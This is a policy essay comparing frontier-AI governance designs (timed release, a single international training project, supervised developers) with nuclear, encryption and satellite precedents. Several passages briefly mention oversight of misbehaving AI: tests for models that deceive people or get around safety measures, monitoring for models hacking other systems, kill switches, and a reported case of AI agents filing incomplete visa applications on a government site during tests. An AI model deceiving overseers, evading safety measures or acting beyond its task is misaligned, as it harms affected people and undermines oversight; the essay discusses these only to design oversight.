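| | Scarce physical input | Ease of copying | Foreign substitutes | Civilian demand | Visibility of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel | Yes | Impossible | Few, mostly state-run | Weak at first | High |
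| Encryption software | No | Very easy | Hundreds of products by 1999 | Strong once the internet grew | Low |
| Satellite images | Satellites and launches | Easy once sold | French and Russian at first, now many | Moderate, with governments as major customers | High for satellites, low for the images |
| AI chips | Yes | Very hard | Chinese chips, slower and in short supply | Very strong | High in large data centres, low in small ones |
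| Hosted models | Chips to run them | Hard, though rivals can imitate the answers | Mostly some months behind | Very strong | High for the host |
| Published weights | Chips to run them | Very easy | Leading Chinese models | Strong | Low |

AI chips have most in common with nuclear fuel, because officials can count them and only a few factories make the best ones. But in 1954 the US government already owned all the nuclear fuel in the country, so it could lend some out on its own terms. Private companies own most AI chips, so a government would have to buy them before it could lend them out. It would also meet far more resistance, because AI developers already spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had to subsidise utilities to get them interested in reactors.

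A chip's purpose is also harder to check than uranium's. Commercial reactors mostly use uranium with under 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment. The same chip can train a model for medical research or one for cyberattacks, so inspecting the chip alone does not show which it is used for.

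Encryption is the obvious precedent for published weights. In both cases anyone can copy the file, foreigners offer alternatives, and a private user can run it without telling anybody. The history suggests that a rule against American publication would be hard to defend once an equally capable Chinese model was free to download. But a state could control the use of weights somewhat more easily. Pretty Good Privacy ran on an ordinary personal computer, while a copy of Ergo needs about 14 data-centre chips. Good encryption methods also stay useful for longer than models do. People still use the standard the US government picked in October 2000, while a model can look dated within a year. Stopping new releases would therefore gradually reduce the value of the copies people already had.

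The comparison between encryption and AI is weakest on harm. Encryption mainly protects its user. When a bank in Frankfurt gets stronger encryption, the police may find it harder to read the bank's messages, but other banks become no easier to attack. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. In 1996 a National Research Council panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. That conclusion can't be assumed to apply to models with strong cyber skills, though it may hold for models without them.

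Hosted models are more like satellites. The company keeps the machine and sells what it produces, so a government can act through the company's licence. The 2020 satellite rule is the most useful precedent here, because it relaxes restrictions as competitors catch up. For AI, the rule would need much shorter deadlines, since even one year is longer than most measured lags. It would also need a better test than a single number, because the benchmark officials chose could determine whether they found that a competitor had caught up.

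A satellite image also shows one place at one time, so officials could keep images of Afghanistan off the market without restricting sales of other images. They can't remove a model's ability to find software flaws as selectively, because ordinary programming draws on much of the same knowledge.

None of the older technologies helped improve itself the way AI may. Some reactors, including the one on Lake Erie, were designed to make more fuel than they burned, but they didn't design better reactors. A satellite company that couldn't sell its sharpest images for a year lost those sales but could keep building its next satellite at the same speed. An AI developer barred from using its own newest model would also lose the model's help with research, and a foreign rival without that restriction might gain on it faster every month. Restricting only outside customers' access would avoid most of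 that loss, because the developer could keep using the model internally. But the government would then have no control over the developer's own use, which could be the most dangerous.

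## Three arrangements in which state control and independent developers both persist

The satellite rule of 2020 let private companies stay in business while the state kept the power to restrict them. Most proposals from company heads, officials and researchers for doing the same with frontier AI fit one of three arrangements. These differ mainly in how many organisations may train frontier models and how soon the public can use those models.

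| | Timed release | One trainer, many sellers | Several supervised developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains | Any developer | One project | Several companies |
| Who holds the weights | The developer | The project, and perhaps the sellers | Each company |
| Who may sell | The developer, at first only to vetted users | Private companies, but not the project | Each company, after testing |
| Who checks | Government testers | The governments behind the project | Auditors, an industry body or officials |
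| Penalty for breaking a rule | An order to withdraw the model | Loss of the next model, or of chips | None at first, perhaps a sales ban later |

### Timed release

Under timed release, a developer gives each new model to government testers, who look for listed skills such as exploiting unknown software flaws. If the model has one of these skills, the developer may offer that skill only to vetted users, such as companies that maintain operating systems or run power grids. The restriction ends on a preset date, or sooner if defenders finish their repairs or someone outside the scheme publishes an equally capable model. The developer keeps the weights throughout and can sell everyone else a version with stronger safeguards.

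Companies already restrict access to some models voluntarily, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Google at first offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and patches software flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. Timed release would add an end date that developers and customers know in advance.

Suppose a model with a new hacking skill reaches vetted users on 1 January, and the restriction lasts six months. A foreign developer will eventually publish weights with the same skill. Attackers get the skill when the restriction ends or when the rival publishes, whichever comes first, so

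time gained = the smaller of R and L

where R is the length of the restriction and L is the rival's lag. The table keeps the earlier assumption that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months.

| | Four-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get the skill | 1 May | 1 July |
| Time gained | 4 months | 6 months |
| Flaws still open on that date | 25% | 12.5% |
| Restriction left after the rival publishes | 2 months | None |

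With a four-month lag, the restriction is useful only until 1 May. For the last two months it would hold back the American developer's lawful customers, who could download the foreign model instead, while attackers already had the skill. With a twelve-month lag, officials could extend the restriction into the following January, but each extra month would achieve less. Only about another 6 per cent of the original flaws would be fixed in July and August, compared with 50 per cent in January and February.

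Giving defenders access late wastes some of the time gained. If testers kept the model for a month before any defender could use it, defenders would have three months before a rival four months behind caught up, and about 35 per cent of the flaws would still be unfixed. Restricting access might also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't distill a model they can't query.

Timed release could be very expensive for developers. In the earlier example, a model cost $1 billion and earned $150 million a month until a free model matched it. If the restriction covered the whole model and vetted users paid little, the developer would earn almost nothing if the free model took four months to catch up and $900 million if it took twelve, so it would lose money either way. Timed release therefore works only if officials restrict particular skills and let the developer sell the rest of the model, as Anthropic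 does with Fable.

Officials would also have to define what counts as a match. A rival's hosted model shouldn't count if its owner restricts the same skill, because attackers can't use that model either. A published foreign model should count if it does about as well on the same unpublished tests. American open-weight developers would have to wait too, since otherwise Amazon could end Anthropic's restriction by publishing a model. The rule would burden Amazon more than Anthropic, because Anthropic can sell a restricted skill to vetted users but Amazon can't publish weights to only a few people.

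If a developer sold a model with a restricted skill too early, the government could order it to withdraw the model. A vetted company that resold its access could lose that access. A developer that published restricted weights would pay a fine, but nobody could get the weights back.

Timed release is most likely to fail because officials stop letting restrictions expire. An official who releases a model before a serious attack will get the blame, while few people will notice the business lost to a restriction that lasted too long. Defences are also never completely ready. Supporters can answer that restrictions should end by default unless officials persuade a judge to extend them. The satellite rule shows that a government can accept such a limit. But a judge might not refuse an extension the week after a major cyberattack.

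Officials might also keep restrictions for reasons other than safety. The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, expects the United States and China to restrict access for economic and strategic reasons. A list of vetted users meant to protect hospitals could then become a bargaining tool in a trade dispute. The Economist suggests that developers could promise some countries the same models as Americans get, in return for data centres. It adds that foreign customers who spend a lot have some protection, because developers would lobby against losing them. Neither such a deal nor lobbying would have helped much in June, when Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the order.

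Foreign developers could also catch up so quickly that a restriction would achieve very little. Even a one-month lag would let defenders fix about 29 per cent of the flaws, but that might not justify testing models and vetting users.

### One trainer and many sellers

A single project could pre-train models and leave later work to private companies. In the version Hadshar and Davidson's note describes, the project trains base models and checks them for catastrophic risks. It may do extra training only where those two jobs require it, which includes building AI agents for its own research. More than five companies then fine-tune the models, build products, sell access and check that each product is safe for its purpose.

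The project can't charge monopoly prices to the public or fund lobbying from sales profits, because it sells no services. It also has no Western rival to race against, since nobody else in the West may increase the computing power used in pre-training.

The project would still need funding. If it cost $120 billion a year, as in the earlier estimate for three merged developers, and six sellers split the cost equally, each would pay $20 billion a year, which no start-up could afford. Charging sellers by use would help start-ups but give the project a reason to raise its prices. Funding it through taxes would avoid both problems, but the public would pay the full cost.

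The project would also have to decide whether to give sellers the model's weights. A seller with its own copy could keep serving customers after a dispute with the project, but every copy would give spies another target. Hosted access would reduce the risk of theft, but it would let the project monitor sellers' requests and cut off any seller.

A seller that broke the rules could lose access to the next model. It is less clear who would punish the project itself. If an intelligence agency asked the project to use its research agents for one urgent cyber operation, the sellers probably wouldn't find out, and the next request would be easier to grant. Supporters of the design admit they need to do more work to show whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

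The sellers would provide some protection, because they would have a commercial reason to object if the project entered their market and the skill to notice if it gave them poor models. Their position would be stronger if they could switch to open weights from abroad, such as Moonshot's. So this design would protect the sellers best if the project did not have a complete monopoly.

#### An international project

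Several governments could share control of the single trainer. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases its design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would ban other training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting model would be unable to automate much of AI research.

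The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire, when to deploy a model and when to publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them, so all nine together would have 67 per cent, just enough for a major decision.

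These numbers depend on how members count votes. Companies and countries that join later could buy 23 per cent of the shares, and companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and members left those shares out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. Only the rule about six founders would then prevent it from making major decisions by itself.

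Forethought adds physical safeguards. Half of the computing would be outside the United States, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders from all the founding countries could use kill switches in the data centres. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse to share the kill switches, and suggests that each country could instead have one for its own chips only. A country that trained a very large model without permission would lose its share of the profits and all AI-related trade with members.

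The plan would leave independent developers a lot of room at first. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion, and the earlier estimate for xAI's Grok 4 was half that size. But the project could lower its threshold. If training efficiency tripled every year, the rate used earlier, it would need a threshold of about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years to cover the same capability. That would stop independent runs costing more than about $50 million.

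Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests a narrower ban that would limit the most dangerous skills, above all automated AI research. It also suggests encouraging helpful skills such as forecasting. More private developers could then keep working near the frontier. Forethought isn't sure the ban is technically feasible. It may not be, because a model that writes software well can already do some AI research.

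The draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The original Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, because it began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. But AGI might give the United States much more power than a satellite network gave its largest owner, and the United States would have the most votes and half the computing when members renegotiated.

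The note's author has become less sure of the idea since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The author also worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating more power than well-regulated private companies would have.

#### An allied partnership with companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual route. The United States, its allies and AI companies would agree on a pilot project, run it, and invest more if the results were good. They would then bring the remaining frontier projects into it, and after that seek agreements with adversaries. An international agency would monitor countries' rules on frontier AI, and only countries that followed its standards could import advanced chips.

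One proposed check on training is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns nothing about the work itself, which should make the check more acceptable to companies than opening their records.

Independent developers would survive the pilot, but merging the other frontier projects into the partnership would end those projects' independence. Governments could stop before that step. By then, a company might have shared its methods with the partnership and come to rely on it for chips, which would make it hard for the company to refuse a merger.

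Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing, and says that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case. Chinese-made chips would weaken it too. Supporters of international projects hope that sharing the benefits will reduce the incentive to compete. Forethought reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries that follow the rules, but a minor share seems unlikely to persuade China to give up its own frontier developers.

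### Several supervised developers

The third design leaves training, weights and sales with several companies and adds outside supervision. The versions proposed in 2026 range from private promises to a regulator that could block a release.

In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the new body would be working by the end of the year.

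The leading developers would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. It would decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would include checks for cyber and biological risks and for attempts by a model to deceive people or get around safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. If the tests worked well, they could become compulsory for any model released in the United States.

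#### Who pays the supervisor

A supervisor can end up serving the companies it is meant to control, which is called regulatory capture. Kahn describes several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren says it favours the firms that pay for it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though the consulting firm SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label.

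An AI regulator would probably be easier to capture, since it would have far fewer members. If membership was voluntary and one company paid 40 per cent of the budget, the regulator would find it hard to ignore that company's threat to leave. The largest companies would also employ most of the people who understood the tests, so they could push for tests that suited their own models and were expensive for newer developers.

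These objections have good replies. Developers compete fiercely, so OpenAI would have a reason to expose a test that favoured Google. Government oversight could also help. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a version under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit power to delegate work to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them. That power was written for financial markets, so Congress would probably have to extend it to AI. A compulsory levy would remove companies' threat to leave, but it would not stop them from agreeing on weak shared rules.

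Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts for practical reasons that the system would start as voluntary, but he wants a clear plan for making it compulsory, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Dario Amodei's plan would make audits compulsory from the start. According to Coin Insider, outside auditors would examine models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation officials can ground an aircraft. This would give the supervisor more power over the largest companies, but it would also make the supervisor a more attractive target for capture.

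#### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a looser arrangement on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems.
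2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Each company can choose its own auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve quite different safety standards.

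Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before there are standards for them to check. That could be useful if the companies let them help write the standards, though they would later be judging their own work.

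Amazon neither signed the accord nor attended the meeting, although it had released Ergo two days earlier. The accord covers the leading closed developers but so far has no effect on Amazon, one of the largest companies in the market.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to check a model from the authority to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, but an evaluator who finds a serious problem can only warn people. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies first to publish who can stop a model, then to sign contracts that give an outsider that power, and finally to accept a law. The contract is attractive because a company can sign it without waiting for Congress.

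Defenders of voluntary rules can point out that such rules often come before binding ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and later became law. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". But a company can use a voluntary promise to argue that no law is needed.

#### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that its four leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel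 office.

On 15 October, the Force adopted a 120-day charter that expires on 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, it commissioned a study of AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to correct problems.

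MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. Clayton said that officials had already told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, and that the Force was considering compulsory incident reports.

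The Force has no published power of its own to stop a model. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC can already punish companies for deceiving customers, so a company that claimed to follow the accord but secretly ignored it might face a case, even though the accord has no penalties.

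Incident reports could make this design work much better, but only if companies trust the officials who receive them. Michael, who leads the committee on reporting, also wrote the Pentagon memorandum that called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would have reason to fear a repeat of June if it reported a new jailbreak to him. Sending reports to a technical agency, with a written rule on when officials may use them for enforcement, would reduce that fear. Clayton says he wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange that doesn't hold developers back, and such a rule would help him get one.

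The Force could also outlast its 120 days. A president can extend a task force much more easily than Congress can pass a law, and most people would probably support an extension after a serious AI incident. If the Force's requests began to determine when each company could release a model, they would amount to licensing without a statute. Supporters can fairly reply that somebody has to coordinate the response when AI agents break into government systems, and Congress hasn't yet created a permanent body to do it.

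#### State audit laws

State laws provide supervisors who don't answer to the president. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to state officials. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

An audit law would go further by requiring any developer that sold a covered model in the state to hire an outside auditor each year. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that didn't. California's legislature passed such a requirement in 2024 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, but the governor vetoed the bill. One of his objections was that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

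The cost test would have protected small developers, but it would also have exempted larger training runs as chip-hour prices fell. A 10²⁶ FLOP run would fall under the law at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, but not at $1.40, when it would cost about $97 million.

Several state supervisors are harder to capture than one national body, since California's attorney general may act when federal officials won't. But a developer could then face several audits of the same model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes a national system instead. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this approach "reverse federalism" because it would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That could spare developers repeated audits. But if the federal law also overrode the state laws, developers would need to influence only one set of officials.

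#### Costs for new developers and rivals abroad

Supervision costs a small company proportionately more. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million a year. That is about 0.05 per cent of what Anthropic spends on computing at its recent rate, but 19 per cent of Z.ai's revenue in 2025. A new developer with similar revenue might decide to fine-tune somebody else's model instead of training its own.

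Belfield replies that a compute threshold exempts small developers, and that a company that can afford a frontier run can also afford to follow the rules. This is true when the threshold is new, but less so if officials lower it to keep up with more efficient training. A state could instead pay for the tests and charge developers according to their revenue. A university or start-up would then pay very little, though it would still lose time to the review.

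Foreign developers could avoid most of the supervision. Compulsory testing would cover Moonshot if it wanted to sell its models in the United States, and Kahn suggests that other countries might adopt strict American standards, just as many rely on American decisions about medicines. But the tests would not cover weights that Moonshot published elsewhere or any model built for a foreign military. The reply is that supervision still reduces the danger from American models, which are the most capable for now. An agreement with China on dangerous published models would help this design more than either of the others, because several American companies would otherwise lose sales to untested rivals.

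### Which developers would keep their independence

The table applies the earlier test of independence, which is who decides on training, customers and publication. It assumes that each arrangement works as its supporters intend.

| Developer | Timed release | One trainer, many sellers | Several supervised developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Lose some choice of customers for a few months | Can't train frontier models unless the project hires them | Keep most decisions |
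| Amazon, as a publisher of weights | Has to delay publishing restricted skills | Can train and publish only below the limit | Keeps most decisions if its models pass the tests |
| Companies that fine-tune others' models | Get some skills later | Depend on the project or on foreign weights | See little change |
| Moonshot | Keeps its decisions, and can end a restriction by publishing | Keeps its decisions while China allows it and it has chips | May need tests to sell in the United States |

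Timed release would produce a free market below a state-controlled frontier. It would work best for developers that sell hosted access, since they can separate a dangerous skill from the rest of their business. Open-weight developers would stay independent only if the restrictions actually expired.

A single trainer would leave no independent developers at the frontier, even if it had many sellers. Independent developers would survive in the free market below the training limit and in countries outside the agreement, so this design combines two kinds of coexistence. The Intelsat plan would leave more independent developers than a strict pre-training monopoly because its limit starts at 10²⁷ FLOP.

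Of the three arrangements, supervision comes closest to letting state control and independent developers coexist at the frontier. Anthropic would remain independent even if a regulator could block one of its models for failing a published test, because it would still choose its next model and most of its customers. It would be much less independent under an informal system that let officials object to any model without giving reasons. The accord formally leaves the companies a great deal of freedom, but it doesn't limit the government's secret reviews or its power to send another letter like the one in June.
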